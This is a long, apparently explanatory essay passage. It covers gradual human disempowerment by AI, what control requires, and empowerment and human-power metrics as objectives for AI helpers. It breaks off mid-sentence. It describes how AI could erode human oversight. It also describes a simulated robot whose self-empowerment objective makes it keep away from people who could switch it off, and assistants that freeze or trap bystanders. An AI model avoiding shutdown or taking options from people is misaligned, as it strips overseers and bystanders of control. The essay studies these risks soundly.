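Culture has so far depended on people to create and spread it, so an ideology that left its followers unable to work or feed themselves would tend to die out. If AI systems produce most stories, arguments and companionship, a harmful ideology could keep spreading without productive human followers.

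A state needs its citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and they can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues note that states funded by oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and often answer to them less. AI could make many more governments less dependent on their citizens in this way. Politicians might also rely on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones, and so keep their formal authority without being able to judge what they are signing.

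Each change can speed up the others. Companies that profit from automation can pay for lobbying and pro-automation media, and the resulting laws make further automation easier. Earlier machines replaced people in only some kinds of work, but AI could eventually compete with them in nearly all kinds. These changes could happen even if no AI seeks power and each system only does an ordinary job, such as raising a firm's profits, keeping viewers watching or cutting a government office's costs.

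*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar process, in which AI sets the pace of business and firms need more AI to keep up. Eventually nobody can remove AI from essential infrastructure without risking collapse. This resembles Christiano's picture, except that citizens might see exactly where such an economy was heading and still be unable to stop it.

Relying on AI doesn't have to disempower people permanently. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the objectives, the rules and who is in charge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to regain it. People could meet both conditions while remaining numerous and prosperous.

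### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. If wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who by default are people. AI may produce most culture, but people with money still decide what to buy. The heads of the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and they are few enough that they could agree to prevent it. The notes conclude that the most convincing versions of the argument involve either misaligned AI or power concentrated in a few human hands. The notes put the chance of everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI at about a tenth of the chance of either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

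A participant in the online debate about the paper answered this kind of objection by imagining two rival teams of people and AIs. Team A's people tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B's people give the same instruction but add that they must stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, it will probably be A, whose people may no longer be in charge. Another participant asked why both teams couldn't survive.

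The answer depends on how much B's condition weakens a team that meets it. A team that gives up 1% of its strength to keep people in charge may do well, but one that gives up half probably won't. This disadvantage is also likely to grow as AI gets faster, because a two-hour meeting is a minor delay if rivals take a day to decide and a serious one if they take seconds.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also presents one scenario as the most plausible version of the danger. About twenty leading AI companies sell systems that don't seek power but don't fully serve their users either. Many customers prefer AIs that play down the long-term risks, and they take warnings from people who still want truthful AI as attacks on their status. Careful people use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. The information people need is available in this scenario, but most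 of them choose not to use it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. They include feedback that worsens the danger, but not feedback that might slow or reverse it. People would interpret what was happening to them, form movements and fight over it, as they have over earlier technologies. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it is less reassuring about whether people could predict events. Jedlička expects conflict to produce sudden shifts, and thinks the worst disruption might come from people's expectations about AI, before the most advanced systems exist.

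### What control requires

A definition of control would help settle what people stand to lose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This excludes goals that would come true anyway, such as the sun rising, and successes that come from pure chance, such as winning the lottery. Controlling the things around us is not enough, because a farmer who has a great harvest but can't cook will still go hungry.

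By this definition, a person, a company or a country can be in control. Each needs the same four things, and the city with 1,000 AI systems could lose them in different ways.

| Requirement | Example | How the city could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals, and replacing them when they fail | A job applicant keeps applying, or decides to retire early | The council accepts whatever bus service the systems recommend and stops discussing what it wants |
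| A working loop of sensing, deciding and acting | A thermostat measures a room, turns on the heating and measures again | Analysts see longer queues but can't tell which rule caused them |
| Enough variety of response | A heater is strong enough for a blizzard and reacts in time | Rules change faster than the council can meet |
| Subsystems with compatible goals | A delivery company's drivers want to arrive on time | The loan system approves houses where the water system plans a reservoir |

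The third requirement comes from the cybernetics researcher Ross Ashby, who held that a system must have enough different responses to deal with the disturbances it faces. Only the responses it will actually use count. A powerful heater that its owner has capped at half power may still fail to keep a house warm in a blizzard.

The deciding step requires prediction. Chin and colleagues cite a theorem by Ashby and Roger Conant that a good regulator needs a model of whatever it regulates. People have to be able to predict what their interventions will do, including later effects that feed back on the original problem. If the analysts lose that ability, the city can lose control even if every sensor and switch still works.

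The model doesn't have to cover every detail. The analysts wouldn't need to follow all 1,000 changes a week if they could reliably predict how a council decision would affect bus delays and water bills. Counting unexamined changes therefore overstates the loss of control if those changes have little effect on the city's goals.

People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention courts that receive large amounts of AI-generated fake evidence and journals that receive many fake papers. Suppose a court can check 50 disputed recordings a month and begins to receive 500. The judges can no longer reliably reach a correct verdict, even though the AI that made the recordings has gained no new abilities. AUP, which penalises an agent for changes in its own abilities, might measure almost no impact here.

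A weakness of the definition is that it covers only attainable goals. If residents give up trying to influence the bus routes and aim only to catch whatever bus comes, they may achieve everything they still attempt. Chin and colleagues list giving up among the ways to lose control, and note that people can keep control at one level while losing it at another. But to detect this loss, a measure must still count goals that people no longer set, as some formal measures of human power do.

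### Why people might stay in charge

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep control even when AI is much more advanced. They point out that technology has so far increased humanity's power to change its surroundings. They expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI, much as factory workers went from manual labour to monitoring and programming machines.

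Rather than have a person approve every decision, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer regular audits, alarms for unexpected behaviour, strict limits on what each system can access, and actions that people can reverse. If every decision needed approval, people would in most cases either approve everything without looking or lose business to someone with a less safe system. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety threshold, so that people can regain control even when the system is too fast for them to follow. Stock markets adopted new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated high-speed trading probably played a part.

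Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be kept under human control mainly by market forces. Companies will be tempted to let AI complete larger tasks from start to finish, which makes its work harder to follow and control. But poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. For example, the medical software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One error was that it based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and such errors are hard to spot in a complex model.

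The market works as a check if a lack of understanding causes mistakes and the company loses money because of them. The sepsis tool fits this description. The city's buses might not, because they could run on time under rules that nobody understands. Passengers would have no reason to complain until they wanted a different service and found that nobody knew how to provide it. The essay also leaves out military AI, where *Superintelligence Strategy* expects competition to leave governments very little choice.

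An easier part of Narayanan and Kapoor's view to test is their prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections. They think human forecasters are already close to the limit set by chance.

Even if AI did outperform human forecasters, people wouldn't necessarily lose the ability to predict. A council that can get better forecasts from an AI and check the AI's track record is in a stronger position than one that has to rely on its own analysts.

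### Control over other people

More control is not always better. In *A new control problem?*, Nyholm (2022) contrasts self-control, which many philosophers consider good in itself, with complete control over another person, which is wrong. Nyholm focuses mainly on humanlike robots and thinks that wanting to control one completely may be objectionable because of what it represents. Controlling an AI that is only a tool raises no such problem.

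The distinction also matters for an impact measure. Suppose an employer reads its workers' private messages to find out who plans to join a union, and an AI helps the workers encrypt them. The encryption makes the employer less able to predict and steer what happens in the company, but it helps the workers pursue their own plans. A measure that penalised every loss of control would count the encryption against the AI.

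Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to achieve one's own goals. The difficulty remains under this definition, because the employer's goal may be an obedient workforce. A designer could exclude goals that consist of controlling other people, or weigh the workers' gain against the employer's loss. Either way, the designer has to judge whose control matters and over what.

Control can also be divided among people. Nyholm lists several aspects of it, including understanding a thing, monitoring it, intervening in it and being able to stop it. An engineer may understand the city's water system while only the mayor has the authority to shut it down. If an AI makes it harder for the two to communicate, the city loses control even though the engineer's knowledge and the mayor's authority haven't changed.

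### Brakes the driver didn't build

Ordinary technical progress also leaves each person understanding a smaller share of the world. Chin and colleagues give the example of a truck driver who did not design or build the brakes, and can only use them, check them and report a fault. They give the division of labour as one reason why nobody ever has absolute control. An AI that had to avoid every reduction in what individuals understand would have a reason to oppose most inventions, including ones that let people achieve far more.

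One possible reply is to measure what people understand collectively. Suppose a society's technology has 1,000 parts, and each of 1,000 specialists understands a different one. Each specialist understands 0.1% of the technology, and together they understand all of it. If the technology grows to 2,000 parts, each specialist's share falls to 0.05%. If 1,000 new specialists understand the new parts, people together still understand everything. If AI designs the new parts and nobody studies them, people together understand only half. Measuring individual understanding would miss this difference, because each specialist's share is the same in both cases.

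The difference could be temporary, since people can study what AI has made. How long it lasts depends on how fast AI keeps changing things. If it takes five years to train a specialist in a particular part and AI replaces the parts every two years, people will never catch up by training such specialists. Some AI-written code and mathematical proofs already work even though no person understands them.

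The other difference is whether anyone still has a reason to keep people informed. Trucks break down without mechanics, so trucking companies keep paying people who understand brakes. If AI maintains the trucks better and more cheaply, companies can stop paying for that knowledge. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of lost dependence on people.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could increase people's effective control, because the AI may be more competent and less selfish than they are. An AI mechanic might repair a car's brakes perfectly and explain them to any driver who asked, so drivers would understand them better than they do now. Even drivers who didn't understand the explanation could test the brakes on an empty road, but a city can't test a new system of loans or water rights so quickly.

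Whether this is still ordinary delegation depends on what drivers can do if they stop trusting the AI. A driver who distrusts a mechanic today can go to another garage. Switching garages would help little if every garage used the same AI and the last human mechanics had retired.

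## Helpers that keep people's options open: empowerment as an objective

Penalties on impact discourage an AI from taking options away from people. A related line of research rewards an AI for giving people more options. It relies on a quantity called empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined in 2005. In this technical sense, a person's empowerment is the most information, measured in bits, that their actions can carry into future states of the world. An AI can try to increase it without knowing what the person wants, because the formula doesn't include a goal, as *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out.

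### Two doors

Suppose a woman has to leave a waiting room by one of two doors, one leading to a garden and the other to the street. If both are unlocked, she decides where she ends up. If the garden door is locked, she ends up in the street whichever door she tries first.

Mutual information puts a number on this difference. It is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an action A and a later state S:

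I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is an observer's uncertainty about the later state, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains when the observer knows the action. Suppose the woman picks a door by tossing a coin. If both doors are open, an observer who hasn't seen the toss has 1 bit of uncertainty about where she will be, and an observer who knows which door she picked has none. The mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the garden door is locked, both observers know that she will be in the street, so the mutual information is 0.

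The result also depends on how she chooses. If she always goes to the garden, her choice tells an observer nothing new, and the mutual information is 0 even with both doors open. Klyubin and colleagues therefore take the maximum over every way of choosing:

empowerment = max over p(A) of I(A; S)

Here p(A) gives the probability of each action, or of each sequence of actions if the measure covers several steps. Engineers call this kind of maximum a channel capacity, the most information a phone line or radio link can carry. In this case the channel runs from a person's actions, through the world, to a later state.

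*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the two extremes. An agent's empowerment is zero if its actions do nothing, and log2 N bits if it can bring about any of N distinguishable states. Eight open doors to eight different places would give the woman 3 bits. Unreliable options count for less. If each of two doors had a 10% chance of leading to the other's destination, her empowerment would be about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

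### A replacement for Asimov's laws

In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) propose that robots should protect human empowerment instead of following fixed rules. Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots three laws, in order of priority: don't harm people or let them come to harm, obey people, and protect yourself. Salge and Polani object that a robot can't apply laws written in ordinary language, since even lawyers disagree about what counts as harm. They suggest replacing each law with a different channel.

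Harm to a person can be measured as a loss of human empowerment, which is how much a person's actions can affect what that person later perceives. Death reduces it to zero, and injury or confinement usually lowers it. In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's way but can't damage the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot blocks the beam so that they can get past, and it falls when the robot stands so close that it gets in their way. A robot that maximises human empowerment would therefore block the beam even without a rule about lasers.

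For obedience, Salge and Polani use the channel from the person's actions to what the robot later perceives, which they call transfer empowerment. It gives the robot a reason to stay where the person can influence it and to respond to them consistently. If the robot always moves the way a person points, its position carries information about where they pointed. But only consistency counts, so a robot that always moves left when someone points right scores just as well. Salge and Polani expect people to learn a robot's habits and use them as commands. That would work with a household robot, but a stranger in an emergency would have no time to learn.

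The robot's own empowerment drops to zero if the robot breaks, so it serves as the objective for self-preservation. This objective can conflict with human control. In another simulation, the robot shuts down whenever a person comes too close. Around that distance, the person can stop the robot by stepping forward, which raises transfer empowerment and lowers the robot's own empowerment. A robot that maximised only its own empowerment would keep away from anyone who could switch it off, whereas AUP penalises an agent for avoiding shutdown.

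The designer must therefore weigh the three quantities against each other. Salge and Polani reject a strict order of priority, because a robot can nearly always find some tiny gain in human empowerment and would never get to the other two. In a computer game they describe, a companion character maximised a weighted sum of the three. When two enemies attacked, the companion saved itself first, letting the player take a minor injury, and then removed both enemies. Asimov's laws would forbid allowing the injury, but the player may well be better off with a companion that survives.

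The designer also has to choose how far ahead the robot looks. A robot that looks a few seconds ahead might stop a bullet, but it would count an environmental law only as a loss of options, because the law restricts people now and benefits them decades later.

### Helping without guessing the goal

An assistant that tries to work out what a person wants can guess wrong. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot guesses B and opens only that one. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would open both B and C. It would leave the other two shut, since A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

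Du and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld where heavy blocks trap a simulated person. An assistant can move the blocks but can't see where the person wants to go. They compared an empowerment-maximising assistant with assistants that inferred the goal from the person's movements. They ran 100 trials for each arrangement and averaged the number of steps over only the successful trials.

| Assistant | Person trapped in the centre | Person trapped in a corner |
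|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% success, 2.6 steps | 100%, 4.4 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55%, 3.3 steps | 92%, 4.5 steps |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50%, 2.3 steps | 90%, 4.4 steps |
| Maximises empowerment | 100%, 4.8 steps | 100%, 5.2 steps |

When goal inference failed, the assistant had usually put a block on the square the person was trying to reach. The person then waited beside the block and gave no further clues. The empowerment assistant avoided this problem, but people took longer to reach their goals. If an assistant has a short list of goals that includes the right one, inference works better.

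Exact empowerment takes a lot of computation because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. Six actions over 20 steps give almost four quadrillion sequences. In the gridworld, Du and colleagues sampled 1,000 random sequences and took the logarithm of the number of different end states. For continuous positions, where nearly every end state is different, they simulated ten random sequences and used the variance of the final positions.

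Variance is quick to calculate but can be a misleading substitute for empowerment. Someone who can choose between two landing pads 100 metres apart has 1 bit of empowerment, while someone who can choose among 16 pads along a ten-metre strip has 4 bits, yet the variance is far larger with the two pads. A gusty wind also increases variance while reducing control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the substitute assumes noise is low and about the same everywhere.

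Twenty people tested this method by playing *Lunar Lander*, a difficult game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's controls but couldn't see the flags. Each person played 50 rounds with a copilot that earned a bonus for empowerment and 50 with one that didn't. They landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the bonus and 17% without it. Players said the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. They also rated it higher for leaving them in control, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. Their comments suggest that this copilot steadied the craft but left them less control over the side thrusters.

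The bonus worked only at a low weight. When Du and colleagues made it too large, the copilot hovered and kept the player from landing, because a craft can reach more places from the air than from the ground. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, had already warned that an agent driven by empowerment won't seek a desired state if that state has low empowerment.

### Using what people actually do

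*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) defines effective empowerment as the mutual information between a person's actions and later states when the person behaves as they normally do. This avoids having to search for the behavior that would maximize the mutual information.

They estimated it with neural networks. One part predicts later states from the current state, the helper's action and the person's action, and another does so without the person's action. Both learn by picking out the state that followed each situation from a batch that also includes states from other situations. If knowing the person's action doubles the predicted probability of what happens next, that action carried 1 bit of information about it. The helper's reward is based on the difference between the two predictions, now and later.

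In the gridworld with two blocks, the method learned more slowly than AvE but eventually did about as well. With more blocks, up to ten, it did much better than AvE, which did worse than a helper that moved at random. Myers and colleagues then used the cooking game *Overcooked*, where a simulated cook, trained to imitate human players, shared a kitchen with a helper. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 with the new helper, 69 with a random one, 39 with one that tried to infer the cook's rewards and 5 with AvE. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the pair scored 8.4 with the new helper and about 6 with each of the other three.

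The new helper learned to follow the cook's lead. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, even though a second pot was nearly full. This made the cook's choice of pot matter more, but filling the second pot might have produced a meal sooner.

Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a minimum for the average reward a person can expect. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, which isn't true of real goals. Krakovna's objection to random goals applies here too, since most states of the real world differ only in ways nobody cares about.

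Effective empowerment also treats a habit as a lack of options. The woman who always goes to the garden has an effective empowerment of 0, so a helper that locked the street door would not lower it. She would discover the loss only when she wanted to go to the street. Klyubin and colleagues' maximum would fall from 1 bit to 0 as soon as the door was locked.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

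Those experiments used games and simple grids. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. Such a model may write a long block based on a wrong assumption about what the programmer wants. If the programmer accepts it, they then have to find and fix the mistake. Ellis and colleagues wanted the model to write the obvious part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

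The approximation relies on predictability. An action that an observer could have predicted carries little information, so a programmer typing routine code has low effective empowerment. The method cuts a finished program at a random point and has a language model estimate how likely the text after the cut is. It finds the longest stretch whose combined probability stays above a threshold, then trains the assistant to write that stretch and stop, without needing ratings from people. For example, if the threshold is 80% and the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.6, the combined probability is 0.91 for the first three and 0.55 for all four, so the assistant learns to stop after the third.

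In simulated tests, a larger language model played the programmer on 554 competitive programming problems. With Gemma 3 27B as the programmer and Llama 3.1 8B as the assistant, the pair solved 17.6% of the problems when the assistant had this training, compared with 7.0% for the best other version of the assistant. With Llama 3.3 70B as the programmer, the figures were 28.2% and 17.0%.

The researchers also ran a double-blind study in which 18 people worked on a Python problem for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One had the new training, with a much lower threshold of about 6%. The other was the original model, limited to 20 tokens, or pieces of text, per suggestion. Seventy-eight percent of participants said they would prefer to use the trained assistant. They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the other's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had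 accepted from it.

The trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person and the other about 333. At those acceptance rates, each person accepted roughly 17 from the trained assistant and 21 from the other. The trained assistant's suggestions were also about half as long. People may therefore have preferred it mainly because it interrupted them less. That is a benefit, but it isn't direct evidence that they had more control over the program.

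Predictability is also an imperfect guide to which decisions matter. A variable's name may be hard to predict yet make no difference. A command that deletes old records may be impossible to undo even though it is easy to predict. Mathematically, an action's unpredictability is only an upper limit on the information it carries into the future. Ellis and colleagues expect the method to extend to agents that take predictable actions on a person's behalf. Mistaking a predictable action for an unimportant one would be more serious there, because the agent would act without waiting for the person to accept a suggestion.

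### Options taken from bystanders

Each of these assistants helps only one person. Myers and colleagues warn that designers must decide whom to empower, and that someone could reverse the objective to reduce the options of political opponents. An assistant can also harm others without anyone intending it. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so the rest of the team can't find anywhere to meet.

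The experiments used small gridworlds with a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal, then get a new one. The researchers generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four levels of ability, and trained assistants either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer and serve the user's goal. They then measured the bystander's effective empowerment over three steps, and counted the bystander as disempowered if this measure was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

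| What the assistant can do | Layouts where the bystander lost empowerment: assistant maximises the user's empowerment | Layouts where the bystander lost empowerment: assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

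The difference between the two kinds of assistant is statistically significant only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as a disturbance, which it removed by freezing the bystander. The other assistant assumed that the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to interfere.

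The assistants took options away in several ways. One that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner, because freeing them would not have helped the user. In a small grid, people are constantly in each other's way, so the percentages aren't estimates of how often this would happen in an office. They also measure only how often bystanders lost empowerment, not how much.

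Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 110 other layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. Weighting the two people equally was also arbitrary, and an assistant in a busy building would need to know which actions everyone there can take.

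Measuring a person's empowerment can detect their loss of influence even when every place remains accessible, whereas relative reachability and AUP count the agent's own options. Suppose an assistant carries someone around a house on a schedule they can't change. They visit every room, but nothing they do affects where they go next, so their empowerment is zero.

### Options nobody wants or knows how to use

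Empowerment requires no list of human values and no guess about a person's present goal, which makes it attractive when a wrong guess would be harmful. But it counts every distinguishable outcome equally. Suppose a helper locks the woman's garden door and opens eight doors to eight empty storerooms. Counting the street, she can now reach nine places, so her empowerment rises from 1 bit to about 3.2, even though she is worse off if she wanted to sit in the garden.

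As a partial remedy, Salge and Polani suggest limiting what the robot counts as a perceivable difference. If the measure ignored differences between storerooms, all the storerooms together would add only one destination. But Salge and Polani recommend choosing sensors associated with "capabilities worth preserving", and a designer can't make that choice without some view of what people value. The coarse variables in the data-centre case led to the same difficulty.

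People also choose to give up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. A helper that maximised the couple's empowerment would have a reason to discourage them from having the child. A helper that only prevented losses would have the same problem, because having the child would still count as a loss. The helper needs some way to tell whether a person gave up an option or someone else took it away.

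The formula also doesn't account for what people know. Suppose the garden door has a keypad, and the woman doesn't know the four-digit code. Entering the right code is still one of her possible actions, and it leads to the garden, so her empowerment is still 1 bit. An AI that changed the code without telling her would not lower it. Salge and Polani point out that uncertainty about the results of actions reduces measured empowerment. But a robot calculates a person's empowerment using its own model of the world, so only the robot's uncertainty affects the result.

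Effective empowerment depends on what she actually does, so it partly reflects what she knows. If she tries one code at random, the mutual information between her choice and where she ends up is only about 0.0015 bits, but it would be 0 if she knew the code and always preferred the street. The measure can't distinguish a person who doesn't know how to use an option from one who doesn't want it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) objects that channel capacity ignores people's limited rationality and has no clear connection to their ability to achieve goals, and proposes a human power metric instead.

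## A rewired switch panel: measuring what people can achieve given what they know

Heitzig and Potham's human power metric measures how many goals a person could attain, and how reliably, given what they know and how they actually behave. They designed it to detect losses that are missed by channel capacity, the quantity behind empowerment. An example is the loss that occurs when someone secretly changes the code on a garden door.

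### From one goal to one person's power

The calculation starts with a single goal, such as being in the garden. C is the discounted chance that the person attains it:

C = 1 if the goal already holds; otherwise C = γ × (average C over the possible next states)

If events end without the goal being reached, C is 0. A goal that the person is sure to reach in three steps has a C of γ³, where γ is slightly below 1. The average depends on a model of how people behave. For each goal, the robot works out what the person would do if they wanted it, and what everyone else, including the robot, would do meanwhile. It never guesses which goal the person really has. Effective empowerment counted a woman who always went to the garden as having no options. This measure avoids that fault because the robot also considers what she would do if she wanted the street.

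Individual power, in bits, combines the results for all the possible goals:

I = log2(sum over goals of C^z)

The number z is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham favour 2. A person who is sure to attain whichever of k goals they choose has log2 k bits. If the woman knows the door code, C is 1 for both the garden and the street, so I is 1. If she has one try at an unknown four-digit code, C for the garden is 0.0001 and I is almost 0.

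Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from conditions that they think any measure of power should meet. If all goals count alike and each contributes independently, the measure must be based on a sum. If delaying every goal equally must not change which of two situations gives more power, each term in the sum must be C raised to some exponent. The logarithm makes the power of separate situations add up. For example, two unconnected panels with four possible results each have 16 combined results, which gives 4 bits, or 2 bits for each panel.

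Requiring z to exceed 1 expresses a preference for reliability. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit, but one who can choose only between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of outcomes, has 0 bits when z = 2.

### Four switches and four lamps

Suppose a panel has four switches and four lamps, and all the lamps are off. A person may press one switch once. The possible goals are "lamp 1 is on", "lamp 2 is on" and so on. Let z be 2, and ignore discounting.

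At first each switch lights a different lamp, and the person knows which one. They can light any lamp, so C is 1 for all four goals and I = log2 4 = 2.

Then an AI secretly shuffles the wires. The person finds out that the wiring has changed, but not how, and presses a switch at random. C is now 1/4 for each lamp, so I = log2(4 × 1/16) = −2. Channel capacity is still 2 bits, because each switch still lights a different lamp.

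In a third version, the AI connects every switch to lamp 1 and tells the person. C is 1 for lamp 1 and 0 for the others, so I = log2 1 = 0.

| Panel | Person's uncertainty about what a press will do | Channel capacity | I | Chance of success for someone who wants lamp 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known wiring | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 100% |
| Secretly shuffled | 2 bits | 2 bits | −2 bits | 25% |
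| Every switch openly lights lamp 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 100% |

Both the third panel and the shuffled panel lower I. With the third, the person can forecast the result of every press perfectly but can't change it, so a penalty on lost predictive ability alone would allow that panel. A penalty on lost channel capacity would allow the shuffled panel, because the person's choice of switch still determines which lamp comes on, even though they can't use this without knowing which switch does what.

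The physical change is tiny throughout, because the AI moves only a few centimetres of wire and one press still lights one lamp. Putting a label beside each switch on the shuffled panel would be an equally small change, and it would raise I from −2 to 2.

For someone who only ever wants lamp 1, the shuffle is a serious loss and the third panel is no loss. A value-based measure that used this person's actual goal would give the same result. The human power metric still counts the third panel as a loss of 2 bits, because the person might come to want another lamp. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) requires a measure of power to reflect steering and not luck. By that standard, the person who wants lamp 1 has no power over the result and is lucky that the AI chose the same lamp.

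### More presses, and a confident mistake

A person can overcome the problem with the second panel if they can try again. Suppose they want to light one particular lamp, try the switches in turn and remember what each one does. Their chance of lighting the lamp is 50% within two presses, 75% within three and 100% within four, so I rises from −2 to 0, then 1.2, then 2. With the third panel, I stays at 0 however often they press.

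Trial and error works here because wrong presses do no harm and the wiring doesn't change. If the AI reshuffled the wires after every press, four presses would give only a 68% chance of success, and I would equal 0.9. A city testing a new lending rule has neither advantage, because a bad rule can ruin people and other rules may change during the test.

A person who hasn't heard about the shuffle may do worse than one who knows about it. Suppose the AI has moved every wire to a different lamp, and the person relies on the old wiring. They feel no uncertainty, yet they never get the lamp they want, so every C is 0 and I is minus infinity. Telling them only that the wiring has changed would raise I to −2, since they would then press at random and succeed a quarter of the time. As with the driver near the cliff, a measure has to test whether people's forecasts are right rather than how sure they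 feel.

### An unreliable panel against a useless one

The metric scores the shuffled panel 2 bits lower than the third one. This ranking is open to question, because a person who is equally likely to want any of the lamps has a 25% chance of getting the right one with either panel. The ranking comes entirely from z. If z were 1, both panels would score 0, and if z were 3, the shuffled one would score −4.

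Heitzig and Potham's main argument for z = 2 is symmetry. A person who fully controls which of k results occurs has log2 k bits. If chance controls the result instead, they think the person should have −log2 k bits, and only z = 2 gives that score. But with z = 2, a robot that couldn't tell the person about the new wiring could raise I by 2 bits by connecting every switch to lamp 1. Anyone who wanted a different lamp would then lose their 25% chance of lighting it.

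Oberman starts from a comparison that needs no such number. One situation gives a person at least as much power as another if they could do at least as well in it whatever they wanted. By this test, the known wiring gives more power than either alternative. The test can't rank the other two panels, because the shuffled one is better for someone who wants lamp 2 and worse for someone who wants lamp 1. Oberman points out that measures which give every situation a score can differ only in how they rank pairs that this comparison can't. To rank such a pair, a designer has to add a judgement about which goals matter or how much to value reliability.

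The list of goals also affects the result. Heitzig and Potham's full definition requires every state to satisfy at least one goal, which keeps I from falling below 0. The panel example broke this rule because the starting state satisfied no goal. If we add the goal "all lamps are off", which is true at the start, the three panels score 2.3, 0.3 and 1. The order is the same, but the third panel now gives the person 1 bit although they still control nothing. Overlapping goals can also raise the score without giving the person more control. "Lamp 1 is on", "an odd-numbered lamp is on" and "some lamp is on" are all certain with the third panel, so together they give the person 1.6 bits through luck alone.

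One way to avoid this is to divide up the possible courses of events so that each one fulfils exactly one goal, as *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) recommends for an earlier version of the metric. The designer still has to decide how finely to divide them. If lamp 1 could shine in eight shades that nobody can tell apart, and each shade counted as a goal, a switch for choosing the shade would be worth 3 bits, which is the same problem as with the empty storerooms.

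### Adding up people and time

A robot that affects many people needs a total, and a plain sum would let it take power from one person to give more to another. Heitzig and Potham use a different formula:

P = −log2(sum over people of 2^(−a × I))

The number a is positive, and a larger a gives more weight to the people with the least power. Let a be 1, and suppose two people have 1 bit each. The sum is ½ + ½ = 1, so P is 0. If the robot raises one person to 3 bits and cuts the other to 0, the sum is 1.125 and P falls to −0.17, even though the total rises from 2 bits to 3. Yang and colleagues tried an assistant that maximised the plain sum of two people's empowerment. Such an assistant would have a reason to make this change.

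With a = 1, no gain to one other person who has 1 bit can make up for taking away someone's last choice between two options. But gains to two such people can be enough. If each goes from two options to five, the sum falls from 1.5 to 1.4 and P rises. To rule this out for k other people, a must be at least log2(k + 1). Protecting one person's last choice against gains for everyone else alive would require a to be about 33, and P would then depend almost entirely on whoever has the least power.

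Each additional person also lowers P. Two people with 2 bits each have a P of 1, and adding a third person with 2 bits lowers it to 0.42. A robot that maximised P would therefore have a reason to discourage births. If people dropped out of the sum when they died, each death would raise P. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that problems about population and about who counts as human are likely to arise in very large settings.

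The total over time has a similar form. In its simplest version:

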